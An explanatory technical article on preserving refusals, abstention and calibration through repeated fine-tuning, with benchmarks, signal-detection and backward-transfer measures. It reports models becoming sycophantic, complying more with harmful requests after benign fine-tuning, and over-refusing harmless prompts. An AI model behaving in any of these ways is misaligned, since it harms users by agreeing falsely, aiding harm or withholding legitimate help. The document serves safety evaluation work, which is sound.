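# Keeping refusals and calibrated abstention intact through repeated capability fine-tuning

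## Background: repeated fine-tuning and what it can overwrite

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works, usually on a modest set of examples that teach a skill such as writing code or answering questions about a company's products. Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, releasing it and later training it again. Each round in this update stream produces a new checkpoint, which is the model as it stands after that update. Every round changes the weights that produce all of the model's behaviour, so training on Python can also alter how the model responds to a request for a weapon. The behaviours at risk include refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, admitting ignorance and reporting confidence accurately. Preserving them requires comparing each checkpoint with a fixed, approved reference model, usually the model from before the update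 stream began.

### How a chat model is made

A developer first pretrains a chat model to predict text, running trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a network and adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next token. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both, typically in three stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced.

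Most companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the training data and code along with the models for *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Both recipes begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to sample prompts. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. The second stage is preference training, in which the model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to make the better one relatively more likely. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or instructions like "write exactly three paragraphs". The model is rewarded only for correct answers.

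Only a small share of Olmo 3's training data concerns safety. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.27 million examples, of which 89,642 (4%) concerned safety. Preference training used 200,000 prompts, including 11,881 about safety. Reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

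Later training stages can weaken what earlier ones taught, even within one planned pipeline. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 at the end. Over the same stages, its average on the whole test suite, including safety, rose from 60.6 to 65.1. The 70-billion-parameter version also lost about six safety points. Safety scores don't always fall, though. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model's score rose from 65.8 to 70.7 across its three stages.

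### Refusal, abstention, honesty and calibration

A model should refuse a user who asks how to make nerve gas at home, but it should answer one who asks how to kill a frozen computer process. Declining the second request is over-refusal. A model needs both behaviours, because one that declined everything would never comply with a harmful request but would be useless.

A model abstains when it does not know the answer, whether or not the question is harmful. For example, if a user asks what Napoleon's cook served on a certain Tuesday in 1803, the model replies that it does not know. A model that has lost this habit makes up an answer.

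For fine-tuning, honesty means telling a user the same answer the model would otherwise give as true. Suppose a model names Canberra when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia. If a user insists that it is Sydney and asks for confirmation, the honest reply is still Canberra, and agreeing would be sycophantic. Ordinary training can also affect this kind of honesty. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model through its training stages. It found that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at preference training and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning, an increase that a test of refusals alone would miss.

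Calibration can be judged only over many answers. For example, a model asked when a treaty was signed and how sure it is might reply "1648, about 70% sure". If about 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right, the model is well calibrated at that level, but if only 40% are, it is overconfident.

### Why updates come in series, and who runs them

Training a model from scratch takes a lot of time and hardware. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 56 days training the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days, and post-training took nine. A team that wants a model to code better therefore has good reason to keep training the one it has. Demands on models also keep changing. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points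 to organisations' need to customise models, add new knowledge and meet new requirements.

Three kinds of people face the task, and what they hold determines what they can do about it.

| Who runs the updates | Original safety data | Training procedure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer issuing successive models | Yes | Full control | Yes, with earlier checkpoints |
| A fine-tuning service, working on a customer's data | Yes | Full control; the customer may choose some settings | Yes; the customer often has access only to the finished model |
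| An organisation adapting an open-weight model | Usually not | Its own | Yes |

Nova Forge, which Amazon announced in AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), lets customers start from early checkpoints and blend their own data with Amazon's training data, which includes a "responsible AI" category. In one sample recipe in AWS's customer guide, *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, half of the mix is the customer's data and 1% of the other half is responsible-AI material, or one example in 200 overall. The guide warns that customisation can affect safety and leaves end-to-end testing to the customer. Open models released only as weights come with no safety data, but anyone adapting Olmo 3 can also download the examples that taught it to refuse.

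Customers of a fine-tuning service may also have to repeat their work, because a tuned model is available only as long as its base model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company will accept no new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform from January 6, 2027, and existing tuned models will run until their base models retire. A customer who still needs the skill after that has to teach it to another model and check that model's refusals again.

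### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Many teams train a LoRA adapter instead (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation), a method that dates from *LoRA* (2021). A network keeps its weights in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds a correction made of two thin ones:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant that scales the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the numbers in W. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

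Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, which are typical of fine-tuning jobs, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Adapters also let one server hold many fine-tuned versions of a model with a single copy of the base model.

Removing a separate adapter restores the original model exactly, including its refusals. This is less simple when adapters are trained in sequence. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, so their third checkpoint is the base model plus three corrections, the later ones fitted to an already modified model. A small adapter also does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, because the product BA has as many entries as W and can shift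 all of them. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics and found that LoRA learned less and forgot less, though it still forgot some.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new. Researchers measure it as negative backward transfer, which means that later training lowers performance on something learned earlier. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the error on the current batch of examples. If the batch contains no harmful requests, that error doesn't reflect any weakening of refusals, so the step can change the weights that refusals depend on in whatever way suits the new task.

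*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this framing to refusals, with safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. L_safe is the model's error on the safety examples, and L_user is its error on the customer's examples. The aim is to lower L_user while keeping L_safe close to its value before the update. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers L_user without constraining L_safe.

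Protecting a model's old behaviour limits how much it can learn from fine-tuning. AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026), a short summary of Amazon's own article, gives figures for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Training on customer data alone raised the score on the customer's task by 17 points, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 0.75 to 0.47. When Amazon's data made up a quarter of the mix, MMLU accuracy was 0.74 and the gain on the task was 12 points. Protecting refusals involves the same kind of trade-off, but the amounts may differ, since this is a vendor's example about knowledge.

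The old behaviour may also not be worth keeping. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, fulfilled 52.1% of harmful test requests before any update, and a method that perfectly preserved its behaviour would preserve this compliance too.

### From small networks to whole sequences

Research on forgetting is older than chat models. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight mattered to the old task and penalises changes to it accordingly. The method adds a term (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)² to the training objective for every weight θᵢ, where Fᵢ is the estimated importance and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The same year David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed gradient episodic memory, which stores some old examples and checks every training step against them. If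 a step would raise the error on those examples, the method adjusts the step until, to a first approximation, it no longer does. Both teams worked with networks far smaller than today's language models, on tasks such as recognising images, where there is an obvious way to score performance on the old task.

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. Much of their paper concerns deliberate attacks, but in one experiment they trained two models for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. One model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could tune only by uploading data and choosing the number of passes through it. The other was Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights they had. They then gave each model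 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5. After training on Alpaca, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After Dolly, it rose somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. The effect varied by category, and malware and fraud were among the categories where refusals weakened most consistently.

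Researchers are less sure why this happens than that it happens. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model may forget its safety training, or helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, since a dataset in which every request gets an obliging answer may teach the model to comply. Bach and colleagues build on a different idea, that tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour because there is far more pretraining data than safety data. The cause matters in practice because reminders should be enough if refusals merely fade, but they have to counteract the new data if it teaches compliance.

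Most developers also update a model more than once, and research in 2025 and 2026 began to address this. Alssum and colleagues still studied only two stages, safety training followed by one customer's task. Bach and colleagues posed the problem for a longer series of tasks, which the model must learn without fresh safety data at each step while its weights stay within the region where harmful compliance is low. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then fine-tuned two models on code, German summarisation and science questions in all six possible orders. Without protection, harmful compliance ended above its starting level every time. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion weights and streams of three to five updates. It is still an open question whether these findings apply to a company's largest model after its twentieth update.

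The protective methods fall into four families. Replay mixes stored or regenerated examples of the earlier behaviour into the new training data. Distillation trains the model to match the outputs or internal states of its earlier version. Regularisation adds a penalty for departing from the earlier model, as elastic weight consolidation does. Isolation confines new learning to weights, or directions in weight space, that do not encode safety behaviour. A model's developer can use any of these methods. An organisation that has only downloaded weights can distil from the copy it downloaded, but it has to write or borrow safety examples before it can use replay. A customer fine-tuning through a provider's service mostly depends on the protections the provider has built in.

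## Specifying which behaviours must be preserved

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's baseline measurements, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.8% of the harmless prompts in one standard over-refusal test and 72.4% in another. A team that picks its test after training can therefore get a low or high refusal rate through its choice of test. Writing the specification before the first update prevents this. For each behaviour, the specification fixes the test prompts, the correct response to each, how replies are judged, the settings the model runs under and the largest decline the team will accept.

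### Refusal has two sides

The specification needs limits on both harmful compliance and over-refusal, because lowering one rate tends to raise the other. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Harmful prompts often come from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 510 behaviours that break laws or widely held norms, in categories such as cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them using a summary of four AI companies' usage policies as a guide. They wanted to compare deliberate attacks, which is why the measure is called "attack success rate", but a team can also give a model the requests without an attack. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did this with 240 of them,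 leaving out copyright, and used a classifier trained for HarmBench to mark each reply as harmful or not. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of a reply could change the measured rate by up to 30% under older keyword-matching measures, and they set the limit at 512 tokens.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as where to buy a can of coke. Others ask how to build a weapon in Minecraft or ask for a fictional character's social security number. Another 200 questions change a few words to make the request harmful, to catch models that answer everything. XSTest has since become too easy to distinguish between good models, and Cui and colleagues note that Llama-3-70B already handled nearly all the harmless questions properly.

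OR-Bench is larger and harder. Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into five borderline ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 toxic ones as a check. About 1,000 of the harmless prompts form a hard subset, chosen because several leading models refused them. In a comparison with experts, the three judges passed 16% of the toxic prompts as safe, and Cui and colleagues estimate from this that about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are actually harmful. The share may well be higher in the hard subset, because several models would probably refuse a harmful prompt that the judges had missed. A team using that subset should read it first and remove whatever its own policy forbids.

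The specification must also define what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects and then helps anyway. With its original system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

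### Telling a moved threshold from a blurred boundary

Suppose harmful compliance rises from 5% to 20% after an update. The model may have become readier to answer requests of every kind, or it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two possibilities. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then:

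discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The formulas assume that the model behaves as if it gives each prompt a harmfulness score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. They also assume that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is d′, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A lower c means the model refuses more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

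Here are a reference model and two possible checkpoints, with invented figures:

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Checkpoint A | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Checkpoint B | 80% | 32% | 1.31 | −0.19 |

Both checkpoints fail to refuse 20% of the harmful prompts. Checkpoint A separates the two kinds of prompt as well as the reference model does but has become more permissive. Checkpoint B has kept its threshold but lost more than half of its ability to separate them.

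Making checkpoint A more cautious, perhaps with a stricter system prompt or a few more refusals in the training data, should restore it. Checkpoint B instead needs to relearn the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. With d′ at 1.31, lowering its refusal threshold until it again refused 95% of harmful prompts would also make it refuse about 63% of harmless ones.

Some experimental evidence supports this division of remedies. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation. Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations shifted the threshold without significantly changing discrimination, as did training the model to imitate a copy of itself altered in this way. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold. The task was tool use, so the results apply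 to refusals only by analogy.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained to refuse a harmful request can also learn to refuse the harmless phrases in it, such as "create a video" in a request for a fake testimonial video. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful intent from each request and trained the model to answer what was left. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose refusals others had removed. After retraining with Alpaca, the model refused 99.9% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. With the matched examples it refused 59.2%, which is still a poor result, and its compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench was 8.0%, up from 1.4% with Alpaca. Across the two test sets, d′ rose from about −0.8 to 1.2, so the matched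 examples made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as less likely to refuse.

Every checkpoint in an update stream should be tested on the same prompts if d′ and c are to be compared. One reason is that z(H) is infinite when a model refuses every harmful prompt. The usual correction, which *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies, adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. A perfect score then gives z(H) = 2.87 on 240 prompts but only 2.40 on 60. Dong and colleagues also point out that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, and that thresholds from two benchmarks are not comparable.

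The system prompt matters even more, because it can move the threshold without any training. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran 13 models on HarmBench and XSTest requests under different system prompts. Every model had a lower threshold under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while the effects on discrimination were smaller and less consistent. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern in detecting AI-written text. Telling models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons but changed d′ by only 0.14 on average. A team that tests the reference model without a system prompt and a later checkpoint with one may therefore mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of training.

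An entry for refusals might read: "With the production system prompt and replies of up to 512 tokens, harmful compliance on 240 HarmBench prompts stays below 8%, full and partial refusals on XSTest together stay below 7%, and d′ falls by no more than 0.3 from the reference model." The team should choose its own numbers before it has a checkpoint it hopes to release.

### Abstention labels that stay fixed and labels that move

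Some questions are unanswerable for any model. If a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, nobody can answer without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, covering unknown answers, false premises, subjective answers, missing context or unclear intent, and "stale" questions about events after the model's training data ends. A team can label all but the stale questions once and keep those labels for the whole update stream. The same is true of questions about invented people and places, provided nobody trains the model on them. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu et al., 2025) taught models one set of facts and tested abstention on a separate set of unverifiable questions, so a drop in abstention couldn't be explained by the models having learned the answers.

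Other questions have answers that the model happens not to know. Shen and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The model's training data ended before that date, so it was right to say that it did not know. After training on that month's news, it should answer "Pope Francis".

Fixed labels give misleading results on questions of this kind. Suppose a manufacturer has a test set of 200 questions about its pumps, none of which the reference model can answer. The reference model abstains on 180 of them, or 90%. Update 3 trains the model on new manuals that contain the answers to 60 of the questions. The model now answers all 60 correctly and abstains on 126 of the other 140, as it did before. Under the original labels, abstention has fallen from 90% to 63%, so the update appears to have removed almost a third of the behaviour. But the model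 still abstains on 90% of the questions it can't answer, so the update did no harm. A team relying on the old labels might reject a good checkpoint or, worse, train it to stop giving correct answers.

Published measures can have this flaw. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) divides questions into known and unknown by whether the initial model answered them correctly, then counts the trained model's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each group. Its table has no entry for an unknown question that the trained model gets right. Such cases may not be rare, even when the training teaches no new facts. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability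 the model gave to the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5.

A team can fix this by relabelling these questions at every checkpoint. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides a procedure that the team can rerun. It samples ten answers to each question, checks each against the reference answer, and counts the question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a set level, by default ten out of ten. A question that the model gets right six times out of ten is unknown at the default level but known at a level of five, so the specification must state the level.

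Applying the procedure to an update stream raises two complications. Cheng and colleagues started with a model that almost never said "I don't know". When a model does abstain, there is no answer to check, and counting the abstention as ignorance would make it correct by definition. The team therefore has to instruct the model to give its best guess during labelling. Some labels also change by chance. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will get ten out of ten only about 60% of the time. Labelling the reference model twice shows how many labels change without any change to the model.

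Relabelling also handles forgotten facts. If an update makes the model forget the answer to a question, its label changes to unknown, and the model should abstain. The forgotten answer lowers the model's accuracy but not its abstention score.

A team can also write fresh questions about things the model cannot have learned. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) takes 300 questions from pages added to the Minecraft wiki after March 2025, and its pipeline can produce new ones from a later cut-off. It also tests each model on the questions without any documents, to check whether the model had learned the answers in training. Its scoring does not count denying that something exists as abstention. For example, when asked about copper horse armor, one model replied that no such item existed, when it could properly say only that it had no information about one.

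The question format also has to stay fixed. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that offering "Unknown" as an option makes models decline questions they can answer, and that format can affect abstention as much as real uncertainty does.

### Measuring calibration

Measuring calibration requires a confidence for every answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. The confidence may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, from a number it states, or from behaviour such as hedging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that a model may be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another. Stated confidence is the natural choice for a chat product, because users normally see only the text. The team will probably have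 to measure the model's calibration before fine-tuning itself, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for the nine recent models they checked, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

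ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, and N is the number of answers. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The risk-coverage curve shows how useful that ranking is in practice. The team sorts the answers by confidence, keeps the most confident share (the coverage), and plots the error rate among those answers (the risk) as the share grows.

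Accuracy can rise while all of these get worse. Suppose the reference model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence in the other 50, of which 25 are right. After an update, the model states 95% confidence in 80 answers, of which 64 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 20, of which 12 are right.

| Measure | Reference model | After the update |
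|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.194 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Expected error rate in the most confident half | 10% | 20% |

The updated model makes fewer mistakes overall, but its confidence is a less reliable sign of which answers are wrong. If a company sends the less confident half of the answers to a human reviewer, the error rate among the answers that go straight to customers is twice what it was before the update.

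No single measure is enough. A model that states 70% confidence in everything and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Its AUROC of 0.5 reveals the problem. But AUROC misses overconfidence, because adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the ranking unchanged. The Brier score responds to both faults, but it can also improve because the model gets more answers right. Reporting ECE and AUROC alongside accuracy avoids most of these problems, as long as the bins and the questions stay the same. A checkpoint that abstains less often will be answering harder questions, so the team should ask every checkpoint for a best guess and a confidence on the full set.

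### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference matters because the original model may already behave badly. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Mistral-7B fulfilled 52.1% of harmful requests before any update and 46.7% after three updates that used distillation from the original model on a set of safety prompts. Llama-3-8B had the opposite fault. It fulfilled only 5.8% of harmful requests at the start, but after three updates with the same method it refused 74.9% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, slightly more than before. Both models would pass a test that checked only for deterioration, but neither would suit most products.

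The specification needs absolute limits as well as limits on change from the reference model. If the approved model already breaks an absolute limit, the team should repair it before fine-tuning begins and use the repaired version as the reference.

Policy can also change between updates. Suppose a company that serves pharmacists decides before update 4 that its model should answer questions about lethal doses, which it used to refuse. If 20 of the company's 200 harmful test prompts concern doses, a model that follows the new policy perfectly will show a 10-point rise in harmful compliance. To keep results comparable across updates, the company has to move those 20 prompts to the harmless set and rescore the saved replies of the reference model and all earlier checkpoints. It must also stop using the old model as a training target on such prompts, because that would bring the refusals back.

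Apart from such decisions, the reference should stay fixed. Comparing each checkpoint with the one before isolates the effect of the latest update, but it can miss losses that accumulate. If the team tolerates a loss of three points per update and each update causes a loss of two, five updates will pass every check despite a total loss of ten points.

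## Measuring backward transfer separately from task accuracy

In research on forgetting, the standard score for how later training affects earlier learning is backward transfer, which covers only the tasks that the update stream taught. A team can therefore report a good score for a stream that has removed most of a model's refusals. Each behaviour in the specification needs its own score, with a margin of error.

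### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task after every update and record the results in a matrix, R. Each row is a checkpoint and each column is a task, so R[2,1] is the accuracy on task 1 after update 2. The diagonal entries, R[i,i], give the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. Backward transfer (BWT) compares these entries with the last row:

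BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ (R[T,i] − R[i,i]), for i from 1 to T−1

Here T is the number of tasks. The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. In one experiment, a small network learned to read handwritten digits at 20 different rotations in sequence. With accuracy measured from 0 to 1, forgetting lowered the network's BWT to −0.08 with one pass through each task's data and to −0.40 with five.

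A model can have a good BWT and still perform poorly on the tasks. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each rotation its own small network, later training had nothing to overwrite, so BWT was zero. But average accuracy after one pass was only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for their own method.

### A version for safety

The formula doesn't fit refusals. No update in the stream taught them, so they have no diagonal entry to compare with, and the matrix needs a row 0 for the reference model. The formula is also undefined for a single update because it would divide by zero, yet Qi and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise after just one. And it uses only the last row, although users may have relied on every checkpoint in between.

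Safety backward transfer avoids these problems. For each behaviour, let s(t) be the score after update t, signed so that higher is better, and let s(0) be the reference model's score. Then:

safety backward transfer after update t = s(t) − s(0)

For harmful compliance and over-refusal, s is the negative of the rate, so a rise in harmful compliance from 4% to 22% counts as −18 points. The same definition works for calibration error with its sign reversed, and for abstention if the team relabels the questions at each checkpoint.

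The team should report the final value, the worst value at any checkpoint, and the change at each step, s(t) − s(t−1). The changes add up to the final value and show which update caused the damage.

Here is an invented stream of three updates:

| Checkpoint | Coding | Summaries | Science | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 45 | 62 | 4% | 20% |
| After update 1 (coding) | 70 | 46 | 63 | 9% | 15% |
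| After update 2 (summaries) | 66 | 60 | 64 | 26% | 4% |
| After update 3 (science) | 69 | 61 | 80 | 22% | 5% |

The task scores were 70, 60 and 80 when the model learned each task, and they are 69, 61 and 80 at the end. Task BWT is therefore (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, which suggests that the stream did no harm. The safety scores tell a different story:

| Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final | Worst |
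|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | −5 | −17 | +4 | −18 | −22 |
| Over-refusal | +5 | +11 | −1 | +15 | 0 (at the start) |

The two final values average −1.5, which almost hides both changes. The model now fulfils more than five times as many harmful requests and refuses a quarter as many harmless ones. Most of the change is in the model's threshold for refusing, c, which moved from −0.45 to 0.44, while d′ fell only from 2.59 to 2.42.

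An average can even make a serious loss look like a gain. Without protection, Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, averaged over the six task orders. Its refusals of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts fell from 72.4% to 12.3%. The safety backward transfer was −27.7 points on harmful compliance and +60.1 on over-refusal, which would average to an improvement of about 16 points.

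*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measures drift as the fall in the average refusal rate on seven sets of requests that a model should refuse. It reports refusals of harmless prompts separately.

Some developers also publish separate figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that reinforcement learning on a safety-trained version of the model raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. In a later training stage, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 10.5% from a rate of 90% would be about 9.5 percentage points.

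### When task scores and refusals disagree

The experiments of Bach and colleagues show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. They trained three models on general instructions, then on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical multiple-choice questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD). They measured harmful compliance on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With ordinary fine-tuning, the results were:

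| Model | Task BWT | Harmful compliance, average over four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.2 | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.7 | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | −18.5 | 16.6% |

Llama had the best task backward transfer and Qwen3 the worst, but the ranking was reversed for harmful compliance. Llama fulfilled 3.2% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and its safety backward transfer averaged −41 points over the stream.

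Bach and colleagues compute backward transfer (BWT) only for the tasks. They report harmful compliance as averages, which do not show the final or worst value. Llama's average is 44%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points that they attribute to differences between the training stages, so at least one checkpoint was probably much worse than the average.

The three models also differ in size and earlier training, so the table doesn't show that remembering tasks makes a model less safe. Comparing methods on the same model is more informative. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning and Bach and colleagues' method of selecting training examples had almost the same task BWT, −1.7 and −1.8, but average harmful compliance was 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.2% with the selected examples. On Qwen3-4B, however, the two methods with the least forgetting also had the lowest harmful compliance.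 Task BWT sometimes tracks safety, but a team can't know in advance whether it will.

BWT can also hide what happened to the tasks themselves. These are Llama's scores under ordinary fine-tuning:

| After training on | GSM8K | MedMCQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.4 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| MedMCQA | 15.0 | 60.1 | 56.2 |
| SQuAD | 24.6 | 59.4 | 70.4 |

The final changes are +1.2 for GSM8K and −0.7 for MedMCQA, which average to about +0.2. But after the medical update, the model had lost 8.4 points in mathematics, over a third of its score, which anyone using that checkpoint for arithmetic would have noticed.

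Some papers define BWT differently. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malicious code analysis, averages the change in each task over all later checkpoints. For Llama's matrix, this gives (−8.4 + 1.2 − 0.7)/3, or about −2.6. The same run therefore shows slight improvement under one definition and forgetting under the other, so a report that gives a BWT should also give its formula.

### How many prompts are enough

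A test set is only a sample of the requests a model might receive, so every measured rate has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's starting rate of 5.8% for Llama represents 14 harmful replies to 240 prompts. The margin of error is about 3 points, or half the rate. The formula for this margin works badly near zero, and gives a margin of zero when there are no harmful replies. A model that fulfils none of 240 requests could still have a true rate of about 1.2%.

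A comparison between two models includes the sampling error of both. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, a team needs about 1,140 prompts per model to tell a rate of 2% from one of 4%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That is more than twice the size of HarmBench.

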